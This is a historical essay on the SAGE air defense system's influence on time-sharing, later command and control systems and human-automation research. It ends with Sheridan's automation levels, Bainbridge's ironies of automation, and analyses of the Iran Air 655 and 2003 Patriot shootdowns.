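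| Independent | Users can run different programs and services | No, one program served everyone |
| General-purpose | Any kind of program is allowed | No, only air defense |

Samuel (1965), in *Time-Sharing on a Multiconsole Computer*, also distinguished SAGE from general-purpose time-sharing systems, grouping it with the SABRE airline reservation system, in which users could ask only a restricted class of questions. Bell, in *Fundamentals of Time Shared Computers*, preferred a wider definition of time-sharing that covered any computer with simultaneous users, including special-purpose systems. SAGE was an early time-sharing system by Bell's definition, but Samuel noted that most people who used the term meant general-purpose systems.

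### McCarthy, Strachey and Fredkin

McCarthy seems to have arrived at the idea of time-sharing without SAGE. He remembered thinking about it around 1955, about when he first encountered computers. In *Notes on the History of Time-Sharing at M.I.T*, McCarthy (1972) says his immediate motive in 1957 was artificial intelligence research, which he believed required interaction. He and Marvin Minsky planned to attach a typewriter to MIT's IBM 704 so that pressing a key would interrupt the running program. Then they heard that IBM had already developed better equipment for interrupting the machine, to let Boeing connect a wind tunnel to it.

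McCarthy (1959), in *Memorandum to P. M. Morse Proposing Time-Sharing*, asked MIT to run its next large computer as a time-sharing system, and guessed that people would get their problems solved at least five times faster. He added that the idea was not especially new. In 1983, he could explain that remark only by saying that he had not wanted to bother distinguishing his proposal from SAGE, "with which I wasn't very familiar". He had no obvious reason to play down SAGE in particular, though he cared about getting credit for time-sharing.

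The British computer scientist Christopher Strachey also proposed "time-sharing" at a conference in Paris in 1959, and several writers have credited him with the idea. By McCarthy's account, Strachey mainly meant fixed programs running side by side, perhaps with one person debugging while the other jobs continued. This is closer to what SAGE did than to what McCarthy wanted. McCarthy admitted that he had at first read Strachey's paper carelessly and assumed they meant the same thing.

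In 1988 Licklider told Aspray and Norberg that he had probably first heard of time-sharing from a young Briton's talk in Paris, but he was mistaken. He had already used the term in the typescript of August 1957, a month before McCarthy arrived at MIT. He could plausibly have picked it up from SAGE's programmers and given it a new meaning, but the only evidence for this is the shared word.

Ed Fredkin provides a firmer connection. He was the programmer whose Soviet bomber broke up at the edge of a SAGE screen, and he later worked for Licklider at BBN. When McCarthy explained time-sharing there around 1960, Fredkin surprised him by proposing to do it on the small PDP-1. McCarthy credits him with designing the interrupt system and a fast way to swap programs between memory and a drum. SAGE had depended on moving routines to and from drums, so Fredkin may have been drawing on his SAGE experience,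 but McCarthy does not say so.

Accounts differ on which time-sharing system ran first. McCarthy thought BBN's was finished in the summer of 1962, while Licklider thought the date was probably 1960. IEEE Computer Society's *Compatible Time-Sharing System (1961-1973)* (2011) dates the first demonstration of MIT's system to November 1961.

### A computer left over from SAGE's successor

The AN/FSQ-32 is the most tangible link between SAGE and interactive computing. IBM was building this transistorized computer for the underground super combat centers when the Air Force cancelled them in 1960, leaving one machine on the assembly line without a site. According to *The System Builders* (Baum, 1981), a history of the System Development Corporation (SDC), the company had already prepared a building for such a computer. In December 1960, SDC proposed to ARPA using the machine to run a laboratory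 for research on military command. The computer reached Santa Monica on a dozen flatbed trucks in July 1961 and began operating in March 1962.

SDC's researchers first planned to simulate conflicts between the United States and the Soviet Union. In one early project, they gave people computer aids for allocating forces. The subjects first used intuition to simplify the problem and then did not need the aids, a result that gave little encouragement to those hoping for human-computer symbiosis.

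Licklider took over as ARPA's monitor of the contract in 1962, and in September the agency redirected it toward time-sharing. Licklider wanted a working system within six months. Herbert Benington, a coauthor of the paper that SAGE centers handed out to visitors, persuaded Jules Schwartz to lead the work and left the company a week later. Schwartz had also worked on SAGE. *A General-Purpose Time-Sharing System*, a prizewinning 1964 paper by Schwartz, Coffman and Weissman, dates the start of operation to June 1963.

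The system gave each program a short turn in core memory. If the next program needed the same space, the computer wrote the first one back to the drum and read in the next. At the speeds Schwartz gives, writing out the largest program allowed, about 47,000 words, took around 0.13 seconds, and reading in another of the same size took as long. Samuel gives a short job's turn as 0.4 seconds, so swapping two programs of this size took nearly two-thirds as long as the turn. SAGE's designers had faced much the same problem with their drums.

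It is well documented that the computer and several of the people behind SDC's time-sharing system came from SAGE or its cancelled successor. The idea of time-sharing came from elsewhere, and Schwartz and colleagues credit ideas from MIT and BBN. The system also used a PDP-1 to handle traffic between the terminals and the main computer. Baum calls it the first large-scale, general-purpose time-sharing system, which is hard to reconcile with MIT's demonstration in 1961. SDC does have a good claim to being early in serving distant users, since someone at MIT used the Santa Monica computer by teletype in October 1963.

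### Why Licklider chose time-sharing over graphics

Licklider's preference for time-sharing is a little odd. The Pentagon had set up his office to improve command and control. The study that led to the office, completed in November 1961, recommended research on better communication between machines and their users but never mentioned time-sharing. The early shared systems were poor at graphics because they could not support intensive use of a display at every terminal. Clark had unsuccessfully opposed time-sharing at MIT in 1960. Yet eight of the first nine organizations that Licklider's office funded were working on time-sharing.

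Engelbart had asked for a local computer and an interactive workstation at the Stanford Research Institute in northern California. Licklider had him connect a display to the AN/FSQ-32 in Santa Monica instead, and Engelbart remembered the first year as very unproductive. This counts against Licklider's later reputation as the father of graphical computing, at least for his years at ARPA.

One reading of Licklider's papers is that he put time-sharing first because he still wanted the linked "thinking centers" of his 1957 typescript. People could share a center's stored knowledge only if they could all use its computer at once. If so, SAGE's network influenced ARPA's early spending on time-sharing, even though McCarthy's version of the idea did not draw on it. A memorandum of April 1963 supports this reading. Licklider addressed it to the "Intergalactic Computer Network", meaning the researchers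 he funded, and described how someone might use programs and data on distant machines.

He also had a simpler reason, cost, which he had given in print in 1960. In 1962 he and a colleague noted that cost had been less of an obstacle in critical military systems such as SAGE, which helps explain why SAGE had interactive screens before most universities did. He told Aspray and Norberg that at ARPA he had deliberately done nothing about connecting the systems, because it was hard enough to get each of them to run. Although SAGE's influence on his picture of a network is documented, it is only plausible that SAGE also influenced how he spent ARPA's money.

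Graphics received more attention after Sutherland succeeded Licklider in 1964. Sutherland soon arranged money for the TX-2 group, which Larry Roberts informally led by then. History of Computer Communications quotes Roberts as recalling, "Nobody knew what anybody should be doing with the computer."

Licklider had a computer console in his Pentagon office for only his last two or three days there. Sutherland inherited it, and generals and admirals kept coming to try it. Sutherland had to move it into a room big enough for just one person, because an admiral with junior officers watching was afraid to touch the keys and reveal that he did not know what to do.

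## Tracing the influence on later command and control systems

The AN/FSQ-32 that Licklider's researchers used was left over from the Air Force's first attempt to build a better SAGE. Volmar counts nearly two dozen "command and control" systems that the Air Force began in the late 1950s, most of them descended from SAGE in some way. Some had the same purpose as SAGE, which was to find aircraft and direct weapons against them. Others were supposed to help generals run a nuclear war, for which SAGE was a much less obvious model.

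### The underground centers

In the spring of 1958, IBM announced a transistorized computer that would take up far less space than the AN/FSQ-7. ADC was just beginning to worry about how exposed its blockhouses were, and McMullen calls the timing "perhaps fortuitous". In May, ADC's vice commander, Lieutenant General Roy Lynn, said that burying the computers deserved study, but that ADC still wanted small computers at groups of radar stations, which could fight a local battle if SAGE failed. IBM then claimed that the new machine would calculate seven times as fast as the old one, and by late June ADC was asking everyone involved with SAGE to support buying a prototype.

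The "super combat centers" planned that November would have kept SAGE's arrangement but moved it underground. Each center would have supervised two to four sectors in an area about 1,000 miles on a side. ADC estimated the cost at $2.467 billion through fiscal year 1964, $272 million more than ordinary SAGE.

The planners issued a revised version on June 19, 1959. It called for buildings that could withstand 200 pounds per square inch, twice the earlier figure, and listed six ways of operating as more and more of the system failed. In the last, the interceptor squadrons operated on their own. On the same day, the Defense Department published a plan that cut the ten centers to seven. Early in 1960, a department study recommended building none of them, because of the cost. ADC and NORAD replied that a system without bunkers would cost more than one with them, which reversed ADC's estimate from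 15 months earlier. The two comparisons may have covered different programs, but McMullen does not explain the change. The Air Force cancelled the centers in March.

### BUIC, a smaller SAGE

The Air Force then returned to something close to Lynn's first idea. In July 1961 NORAD asked for small computers at 70 radar stations. As McMullen puts it, NORAD wanted "a little SAGE to back up the big SAGE". ADC thought 29 were enough, and the two headquarters settled on 34. The program became known as Back-Up Interceptor Control, or BUIC.

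The first stage, BUIC I, returned to the manual method and was ready for limited use by December 1962. Canada had not agreed in time to take part, so the backup ended at the border. For the second stage, BUIC II, each station was to have a computer that could take data from five radars, follow 40 tracks and handle ten interceptions at once. The computer would send guidance to fighters and BOMARC missiles by data link, while staff would enter reports from SAGE centers and warning aircraft by hand.

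These figures are very close to those of the Cape Cod System, which tracked 48 aircraft and controlled ten interceptions in 1953. A decade later, planners wanted to put about that much capacity into a single radar station with six display screens. They were also moving control of the battle back to the radar stations, where Michigan's engineers had wanted to keep it before the Air Force chose Lincoln's plan.

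Several of SAGE's contractors went on to work on BUIC. MITRE helped write the specifications, which ADC thought were so restrictive that they might discourage companies with suitable existing equipment from bidding. Burroughs, which had built the AN/FST-2 for SAGE's radar sites, won the contract with a version of a computer it already made. SDC's training program moved to BUIC on a much smaller scale. The company's air defense revenue, once $40 million a year, had fallen to about $5 million by 1971.

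BUIC II was late, as SAGE had been. In March 1962 the Defense Department expected the first computerized stations in 1963 and all 34 by 1965. Burroughs delivered the first equipment to North Truro, Massachusetts, in September 1964, and the Air Force hoped to have it working a year later. Programming was again a problem. In 1963 NORAD had objected to a schedule that would have left computers idle for four or five months while programmers finished their work.

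The Air Force also had to use its existing air defense budget to pay for some protection against missiles. It gave up some protection against jamming by cutting its remaining purchases of one frequency-diversity search radar from 17 to 12, and of a height finder from 50 to 24. With other reductions, this was supposed to free about $100 million.

Even then the backup was limited. General John Gerhart, who commanded CONAD, pointed out in October 1963 that the Air Force expected to have only ten BUIC II centers by the middle of 1965, and that together they could control about 100 interceptions. That was enough for less than a tenth of the available weapons.

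MITRE had suggested a more radical way to survive an attack. The computer would travel in vans among three sites about 25 miles apart, on a random schedule, so that an enemy would have to destroy all three. NORAD proposed replacing SAGE with 38 of these mobile units. Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara praised NORAD's imagination but refused to fund the proposal. ADC also wanted to put the radar and the controllers in large aircraft. But engineers disagreed about whether an airborne radar could distinguish planes from echoes off the land below, and in late 1963 the Air Force postponed the idea until after 1970.

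In November 1964 the Defense Department rejected a plan to replace SAGE entirely with an improved BUIC. It chose instead to install 14 BUIC II stations and later replace them with 19 BUIC III stations, each with about twice the capacity. Officials judged that this would work about as well for considerably less money. By 1972 there were 12 BUIC III stations and six SAGE centers, which the Air Force considered enough for the few interceptors it still had. Volmar writes that BUIC can be seen as either SAGE's successor or its "subtraction".

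### NATO and air traffic control

SAGE's influence abroad is harder to establish. The historian Thomas Hughes, whom Volmar quotes, lists the NATO Air Defense Ground Environment among the systems that the Air Force funded after SAGE. It shared SAGE's purpose and the words "Ground Environment" in its name, so some borrowing is likely, but these similarities do not show which decisions NATO's designers left to officers.

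The connection with American air traffic control is firmer, because the two networks shared equipment. In March 1964 ADC listed 161 radars that it wanted to keep through 1970, and 31 of them belonged to the FAA. A year later officials had agreed to share 82 radars. They were also planning to replace the AN/FST-2 at various sites with the transistorized Common Digitizer, so that air traffic controllers and air defense crews would work from the same processed radar data.

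People and methods from SAGE also moved to other projects. MITRE offered the FAA its experience with SAGE, and Hughes counts the FAA's automated control centers among SAGE's descendants. Western Electric had trained close to 500 engineers to test SAGE sectors. In *Stories about SAGE*, Robert Martina recalls that many of them left when the work wound down in the early 1960s, and that NASA and its contractors hired an especially large share.

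Air traffic control suited the SAGE pattern better than air defense did. Like an intercept director, a controller needs an up-to-date track for every aircraft from the computer, but uses it to keep aircraft apart. The pilots want the controller to see them. They file flight plans and do not jam the radar, and many carry transponders. The FAA could also judge its system every day by whether aircraft stayed safely separated, whereas ADC could judge its system only through exercises.

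Good results in air traffic control would therefore be weak evidence of how SAGE would have performed against bombers. The idea of sharing this work between people and machines also need not have come from SAGE, since Fitts and colleagues had described a semi-automatic system for air traffic control in 1951.

### How "command" met "control"

Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers, was the next to want computers. Earnest, who took part in what followed, described it in essays he posted in 1990. Generals, officials and members of Congress often toured the SAGE centers. They saw a dim room full of large glowing consoles, each with its own telephones, reading lights and electric cigar lighter, and Earnest thought they concluded that a place for running a war should look like this. General LeMay could not let another command have advanced computers when SAC had none, so SAC got its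 own control system, although Earnest wrote that "there was not much for it to do."

According to Earnest, the phrase "command and control" began as an accident, because the two words happened to be adjacent in the name Strategic Air Command Control System and the pairing suggested something profound to certain officers. Volmar thinks that the term evolved and that no single text explains it, but his dates are compatible with Earnest's story. He finds nobody calling SAGE a command and control system before 1958. The armed forces' joint dictionary for that year defined "command" and "control" separately, and the 1962 edition added the combined term. By about 1960, officials were using the term for systems that often had little in common.

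Earnest is more reliable on the engineering than on LeMay's motives. He was probably wrong about the officers' clubs on LeMay's bases, and he cites no document for this story either. But he spent 11 years helping to design military computer systems, including the World Wide Military Command and Control System, which he left in 1965. He recalled that the specifications for the new systems generally set no measurable level of performance. The buyers seemed to assume that computers would do what a headquarters already did, but faster and better.

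Earnest also saw firsthand how the Air Force treated alternatives to SAGE. His group at MITRE had to study a fast, long-range interceptor, which he calls the F-109, with a radar good enough to find bombers without much help from the ground. The group proposed spreading these fighters among civilian and military airfields so that they could keep fighting after SAGE stopped working. The Air Force had apparently expected SAGE's designers to reject the aircraft. A colonel wrote a refutation, and anyone who asked for the study had to take the refutation too. This is only Earnest's side of the dispute, and the interceptor may have had faults that he leaves out.

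There is some evidence that headquarters needed a better system, and that at least some officers wanted one for reasons other than envy of SAGE. According to Sturm (1967), in *The Air Force Command and Control System 1950-1966*, the Air Force headquarters command post set up communications with its counterparts in the field in the early 1950s. This manual system quickly became a vital center for warning of a national emergency, but it never did all that battle staffs wanted. A bomber command also has plenty of routine work that a computer can help with, such as tracking which aircraft are ready to fly.

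### Tracking and planning

The SAGE pattern is poorly suited to planning, however, which is a different task from keeping count. An AN/FSQ-7 following the 400 tracks in its specification and updating each one every five seconds would have made 4,800 predictions a minute. A radar return would soon have shown the size of the error in most of them, so engineers could adjust the program and measure whether it had improved.

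A commander makes few decisions and may see their results only once, in a war. Suppose a commander has 40 fighters and 30 bombers are approaching. Sending all the fighters should stop 20 bombers. Sending 25 should stop 15, and the 15 fighters held back could stop nine bombers from a second wave, if one comes. Holding the reserve lets five more bombers through now and may stop nine later, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of a second wave is more than five in nine. A computer can do this sum instantly, but no radar can measure the chance of a second wave. If the commander has to guess it, the computer has done only the easy part. The subjects in SDC's force-allocation project, who found that they could do without their computer aids, had run into much the same problem.

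Earnest accepted that engineers had to design SAGE from the top down, since nothing like it existed. But for systems that gather information and help people analyze it, he thought designers should start with the lowest-level tasks, find out which ones a computer helps with, and only then connect them. Designers who tried to build everything at once took so long to make the system stable that the requirements changed before they finished. He thought this approach persisted because contractors often profited from failures and the officials who started a project had usually moved on before it collapsed.

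The history of BUIC partly supports his argument. The Defense Department improved it in stages instead of replacing SAGE in one step, and its buyers knew how many tracks and interceptions to expect. BUIC was still late, so clear requirements were evidently not enough to keep a project on schedule.

The larger command systems did have a poor reputation by the 1980s. Volmar reports that many experts then thought the separate systems of the 1950s had become entrenched, incompatible and unreliable. One of them, Bruce Blair, wrote in 1985 that the weaknesses of American command systems had made the size of the superpowers' arsenals practically irrelevant. Much of this criticism was about whether the systems would survive an attack and work together. It does not show that computers were useless to commanders, the harsher view Earnest sometimes takes.

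### Four verdicts on SAGE

Historians have used these later systems to assess SAGE. The most favorable assessment is Kent Redmond and Thomas Smith's, in *From Whirlwind to MITRE* (2000). Volmar quotes them as saying that the American computer industry learned from the project how to build large, connected systems that respond to events as they happen, and that the project set the pattern for later military and space systems. They also credit it with training thousands of programmers and field engineers.

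Redmond knew a less flattering version, because in 1961 he had written a secret history with Harry Jordan, an Air Force historian. It documented what Volmar describes as incessant, severe and often embarrassing administrative failures. Little of the Air Force's side reached the later public accounts. Volmar attributes this less to secrecy than to the interests of the authors' new sponsors at MITRE.

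In *Rescuing Prometheus* (1998), Hughes expects critics to point out that SAGE was inadequate against both bombers and missiles, and supporters to stress how much other projects learned from it. He compares it to the Erie Canal, which trained a generation of American engineers. The comparison is perhaps less helpful than he intended, since the canal also served its intended purpose of carrying freight, while SAGE may not have been able to stop an attack.

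In *The Closed World* (1996), Paul Edwards considers SAGE's military value minimal but argues that it "worked" as industrial policy, because it put government money into a major new industry, and as ideology, because an impression of active defense made people feel less helpless about nuclear war. Volmar accepts much of the general critique, though he finds Edwards vague about how a sector operated and completely inaccurate about SAC's system. He also notes that Edwards, like Hughes, credits SAGE with useful results other than continental defense.

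Volmar objects that these results came later and were unexpected. The Air Force did not start SAGE to train programmers or found a software industry, and nobody could have promised either in 1950 or even in 1958. The people who later called these results SAGE's achievements were often the engineers who had applied the technology in later projects.

He explains the decisions with the "garbage can model," a theory from organizational sociology that Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen published in 1972. In this model, problems, solutions and people with time to attend to them arrive separately, and a decision combines whichever happen to be present at the same time. The usual assumption, by contrast, is that an organization notices a problem, looks for solutions and picks one. In the model, the organization describes the result as planned only afterward. March and a colleague compared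 this kind of decision-making to soccer on a sloping round field with many goals, where people wander in and out of the game and kick whatever ball comes near.

The super combat centers are a good example, although the phrase "garbage can" sounds harsher than the events deserve. IBM had a new computer just as ADC had a new worry, and ADC's preference changed within weeks. BUIC fits less well because planners began with a definite problem, missiles, and turned down the vans and postponed the aircraft for understandable cost and engineering reasons. Volmar also goes too far in suggesting that SAGE's users set no standard for judging it. The Air Force had at least specified how many tracks the computer must handle, but it lacked an agreed standard for the defense as a whole, such as the share of bombers it had to stop.

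### What descent can prove

The four verdicts differ less over the facts than over what to evaluate. Redmond and Smith judge a development project, which produced a working computer and skilled people. Hughes judges how far its methods spread. Edwards holds that SAGE could fail as a weapon and still succeed politically. Volmar thinks that "success" and "failure" explain very little about how the Air Force came to build SAGE. None of these positions requires that SAGE could have stopped a Soviet raid. But to show that the wider benefits justified the cost, Hughes or Redmond and Smith would need to compare them with what the government could have gained by spending the same money directly on computing.

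The many later systems descended from SAGE are also weak evidence that it divided work well between people and computers, because companies and engineers that move from one project to the next bring their habits along, good or bad. The changes experienced users asked for are better evidence. In May 1963, after nearly five years of operating SAGE, ADC finished a study of air defense through 1975, led by its head of plans, Major General Arthur Agan. The study group recommended replacing SAGE with 42 radar aircraft and improved BUIC computers at 46 sites. They wanted a system that was cheaper to run and harder for missiles to destroy, but they did not ask to return to plotting boards or remove the controllers.

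## Later studies of people supervising automated air defense

An intercept director who watched a data link steer a fighter was doing what engineers later called supervisory control. Thomas Sheridan, an MIT engineer who studied remotely operated machines, developed the idea. In supervisory control, a computer with its own sensors and motors runs a process for short periods and under limited conditions. A person monitors it and occasionally steps in to reprogram it or take over. The question of how much control that person really has became urgent after Aegis, a naval air defense system, and Patriot, an Army one, shot down aircraft that were not enemies.

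### Sheridan's supervisor and the ten levels

In the late 1970s Sheridan's laboratory was developing a mechanical arm that an operator could teach by pressing buttons, for example to take a nut off a bolt. The arm gripped the nut, turned it half a turn and pulled. Resistance above a set level meant the nut was still on the thread, so the computer released it and repeated the routine. The operator could take control at any time by pulling the control stick.

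Sheridan later divided the supervisor's work into planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing faults, intervening and learning from experience. SAGE's officers were supervisors in only part of this sense, because they could monitor and intervene but couldn't reprogram the computer.

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, described ten levels of automation:

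1. The person does the whole job.
2. The computer offers options.
3. The computer offers options and suggests one.
4. The computer selects an action, and the person decides whether to carry it out.
5. The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves.
6. The computer selects an action and carries it out unless the person stops it in time.
7. The computer does the job and always tells the person what it did.
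8. The computer does the job and tells the person only if asked.
9. The computer does the job and determines whether the person needs to know.
10. The computer determines whether to do the job at all and whether to tell anyone.

The biggest change for the person comes between levels 5 and 6. If the person is distracted, nothing happens at level 5, but the action goes ahead at level 6. Lincoln Laboratory had wavered between much the same two arrangements for assigning weapons in its 1952 papers.

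### Classifying SAGE

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, rated four functions separately because a single number is too coarse for a system that does several things. The functions were gathering information, analyzing it, deciding what to do and carrying out the decision. The researchers also argued that automation changes what people do instead of simply replacing part of it.

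The table applies their scheme to SAGE's four tasks. The numbers are approximate and refer to the ten levels.

| Task | Gathering | Analysis | Decision | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking | Mostly automatic | Automatic | 7 for clear returns, 1 in masked areas | Automatic once a track existed |
| Identification | Mostly automatic | Automatic comparison with flight plans | 7 for aircraft that matched, about 2 for the rest | Computer or operator applied the label |
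| Weapons assignment | Partly automatic | Automatic calculation of interception points | 2 or 3 | Officer gave the order, computer transmitted it |
| Guidance | Mostly automatic | Automatic | 4 by voice, 6 by data link | Pilot flew the aircraft |

SAGE's decisions ranged from level 1 to level 7 of automation, so the term "semi-automatic" gives little information about any particular one. Nearly all of the analysis was automatic. Officers had the most freedom in assigning weapons.

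The rating also depends on whose control is being rated. A heading sent by data link was level 6 for the intercept director, since it went out unless he intervened, but closer to level 4 for the pilot, who could decline to fly it. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study human factors in complex systems, agree with a critic of such models that the models may not describe how operators behave in real installations. The scheme helps identify where a person could have intervened, but not whether anyone would have done so.

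There is little sign that these ideas came from SAGE, although it was a very early example of supervisory control. Sheridan's history of supervisory control starts with crude remote-controlled machines for earthmoving and the mechanical arms that Argonne National Laboratory built for handling dangerous materials. *Forty-five years of man-machine systems* (Sheridan, 2020) divides the wider field into three 15-year phases, beginning in 1940, and places the use of computers to aid operators' decisions in the last phase, after about 1970. SAGE had been using computers this way since 1958.

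### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, made the best-known argument against leaving a person to watch a machine. She was writing mainly about chemical plants and power stations. She argued that designers automate what they can and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of tasks they couldn't automate. They also expect the operator to take over when the automation fails, which is when the work is hardest.

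By then the operator may have lost the necessary skill. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new setting, but after months of only monitoring the controls, the same person may overshoot and correct repeatedly, as a novice does. The operator may also be unable to tell whether an odd response comes from the fault or from a clumsy correction.

Knowledge of the immediate situation is harder to recover. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. They needed to know about recent events, predictions and decisions as well as the current readings. An operator who has to take over suddenly has no time to learn all this.

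Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. Vigilance experiments had shown that even highly motivated people can't keep watching a source of information for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Alarms help, but someone has to notice when an alarm fails. If engineers installed the computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person, the operator can't check every decision as it happens and can at best judge whether the results look acceptable.

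Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for part of each shift, or giving them regular practice on a simulator. She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because an automatic controller that compensates for a growing fault can hide it until it is beyond control. Operators of the most reliable systems might need the most training, since they would get the least practice on the job.

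Much of this fits SAGE. Its crews had long quiet nights, and its simulated raids provided some of the practice that Bainbridge recommended. She also worried that the first automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later recruits could not match. SAGE's early crews probably had the same advantage, since ADC ran each sector manually until the day it switched to SAGE.

Her paper is an argument supported by other people's studies, and most of her examples come from industry. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review of three fields that depend on technology, found that the ironies remained even though the technology had become faster and more reliable.

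### When a person improves the result

Chinnis, Cohen and Bresnick (1985), in *Human and Computer Task Allocation in Air Defense Systems*, describe a small experiment for the Army that tested people on one of SAGE's tasks. Inexperienced subjects labeled simulated aircraft as friendly or hostile. Each aircraft's identity had to be judged from five clues, none of them conclusive. The computer used four, and the subjects had to learn the fifth for themselves.

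The experimenters compared four arrangements. In one, the subjects made every identification, and in another the computer did. In an "override" arrangement, the computer made the identifications and the subjects could reverse them. In a "screening" arrangement, the computer directed their attention to the aircraft whose clues conflicted most.

Every arrangement that included a person beat the computer alone when there were few aircraft. When there were many, people provided their full benefit only under screening. Under override, they could correct any error but had to find it first.

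The experimenters had given people a clue that the computer lacked, which gave them some built-in advantage. The result is still relevant to real systems, where an officer may know something the programmers left out. SAGE's handling of unmatched aircraft was also a kind of screening, and it had the same weakness, because nobody checks when the computer's clues agree, even if they are wrong.

### Aegis and Iran Air Flight 655

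On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship carried Aegis, which combined a long-range radar with computers, displays and missiles. As in SAGE, the computers tracked aircraft and people decided what to shoot at.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) used data tapes from the USS *Vincennes* to reconstruct the flight. The airliner had taken off from Bandar Abbas, which was also a military airfield, while the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats.

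| Time (GMT) | Distance in nautical miles | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | The ship's radar detects the aircraft |
| 06:50 | About 40 | Crew members report an F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | 28 | The ship tells headquarters it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away |
| 06:52 | 20 | The captain, Will Rogers, holds his fire |
| 06:53 | 15 to 16 | Another American ship, *Sides*, sends the last warning on the civilian distress frequency |
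| 06:54 | About 9 | Rogers orders two missiles fired |

The missiles struck the airliner eight miles from the ship, at 13,500 feet. The plane had been climbing since takeoff within its assigned air corridor and transmitting a civilian transponder code.

The F-14 label came from a brief reply in a military code. An operator had pointed the device that interrogated transponders at the area around Bandar Abbas. The device did not follow a selected aircraft automatically, so the operator had to keep adjusting its range by hand. The reply may have come from a military aircraft on the ground, carried by unusual atmospheric conditions. The investigators could not confirm the source, but the main radar system never recorded that code for the airliner.

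The crew's other serious mistake concerned the aircraft's altitude. The four large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude in real time, so operators had to read it as a number on smaller displays at their consoles. One petty officer repeatedly called out that the aircraft was descending, although his own display would have shown it climbing. The air warfare officer beside the captain passed this on without checking his own display. He later said he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable.

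Rogers learned of a possible threat about four minutes before he fired, but he was occupied with the gunboats and had less than a minute for the final decision. The first report of a descent came 20 to 30 seconds before that decision. The crew knew from intelligence reports that an F-14 carrying ordinary bombs would have to come within two miles to attack. The aircraft was covering five or six miles a minute, so it would have taken 70 to 84 seconds to get that close from nine miles. Rogers could not have used all of that time, because his missiles needed some distance to work.

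Aegis had more automatic settings, but the decision to fire was not automated, and Rogers turned the firing key himself. In *Wired for War* (2009), the writer P. W. Singer says the system was in its semi-automatic mode and blames the crew for trusting the computer too much. But the tapes suggest that the computer had the correct altitude and the officers trusted one another instead.

The senior officers who reviewed the findings disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that the altitude report had determined the decision to fire, since the aircraft was approaching and had not answered warnings. General George Crist, who headed the regional command, thought the report might have been pivotal. Crist's view seems more persuasive for the last minute, because Rogers had already held his fire at 20 miles. But Crowe was probably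 right that a correct altitude would not have proved the aircraft harmless.

The crew's version also reached the public. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe first announced that the aircraft was diving, outside its normal corridor and flying faster than 500 miles an hour. The investigators found that it was climbing, inside the corridor and flying at no more than 475 miles an hour.

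### Patriot in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the Army's Patriot system was more automatic. Its computer could classify an incoming object and recommend firing at it. In automatic mode, it would fire unless an operator intervened, which is level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. The Army wanted the speed of automatic firing against ballistic missiles, which might leave a crew only seconds to act.

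On March 23 a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both men aboard. The computer had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, published in 2004, found that the crew had about a minute to decide. They had interrogated the Tornado's transponder and received no reply, probably because the transponder had failed. Much of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the wider airspace. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

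The next day, an American F-16 pilot's instruments warned him that a radar had locked on to him. He fired at the radar, which belonged to a Patriot battery. Nobody was hurt. On April 2, Patriot missiles shot down a Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the computer was showing a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the launchers made ready, apparently without intending to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

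A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported on Patriot in 2005. It found that the system had operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. It also blamed poor transponder identification and weak links with other sensors. It recommended giving operators more control over major actions.

The task force pointed out that real targets for Patriot were rare. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles. If the computer had mistaken a friendly aircraft for a missile only once in 10,000 sorties, it would have done so about four times, nearly half the number of real missiles engaged. An operator trained to expect missiles would have had little reason to suspect such errors.

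### Training and organization

Some reply to such criticism that the machines mostly worked and the people were badly prepared. Before the Pentagon released the findings on Flight 655, Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that the investigation would blame the operators. Crowe wrote that Aegis had performed as designed and that nobody had ever advertised it as able to identify aircraft types.

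Good evidence supports this reply. Rogers had moved his best air warfare officer to the seat beside him, and a less experienced officer, who had qualified only through on-the-job training, had taken over the usual air warfare post. Crist thought the change had removed a check on the reports reaching the captain. *Sides* was about 18 miles away and had a less capable system. Its commander, David Carlson, later wrote that he had judged the same aircraft not to be a threat. However, Carlson was not in a gunfight, and the aircraft was not heading for his ship.

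The investigators also called in a psychiatrist and a physiologist to explain why the crew had misread correct data. The two suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are sure of what is happening reject information that doesn't fit. This could happen with paper plots as well as computer displays.

But the displays made the mistake easier to make and harder to catch. Crowe himself wanted the large screens to show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending, and thought the captain needed a way to separate crucial information from the rest. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci promised changes to the displays as well as psychological testing of operators. Adding information alone would not have been enough. GSAW (2020), a presentation at a workshop on satellite ground systems, adapts a list by Sheridan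 that includes the advice to give operators everything they might want to know, and objects that this will surely overwhelm them.

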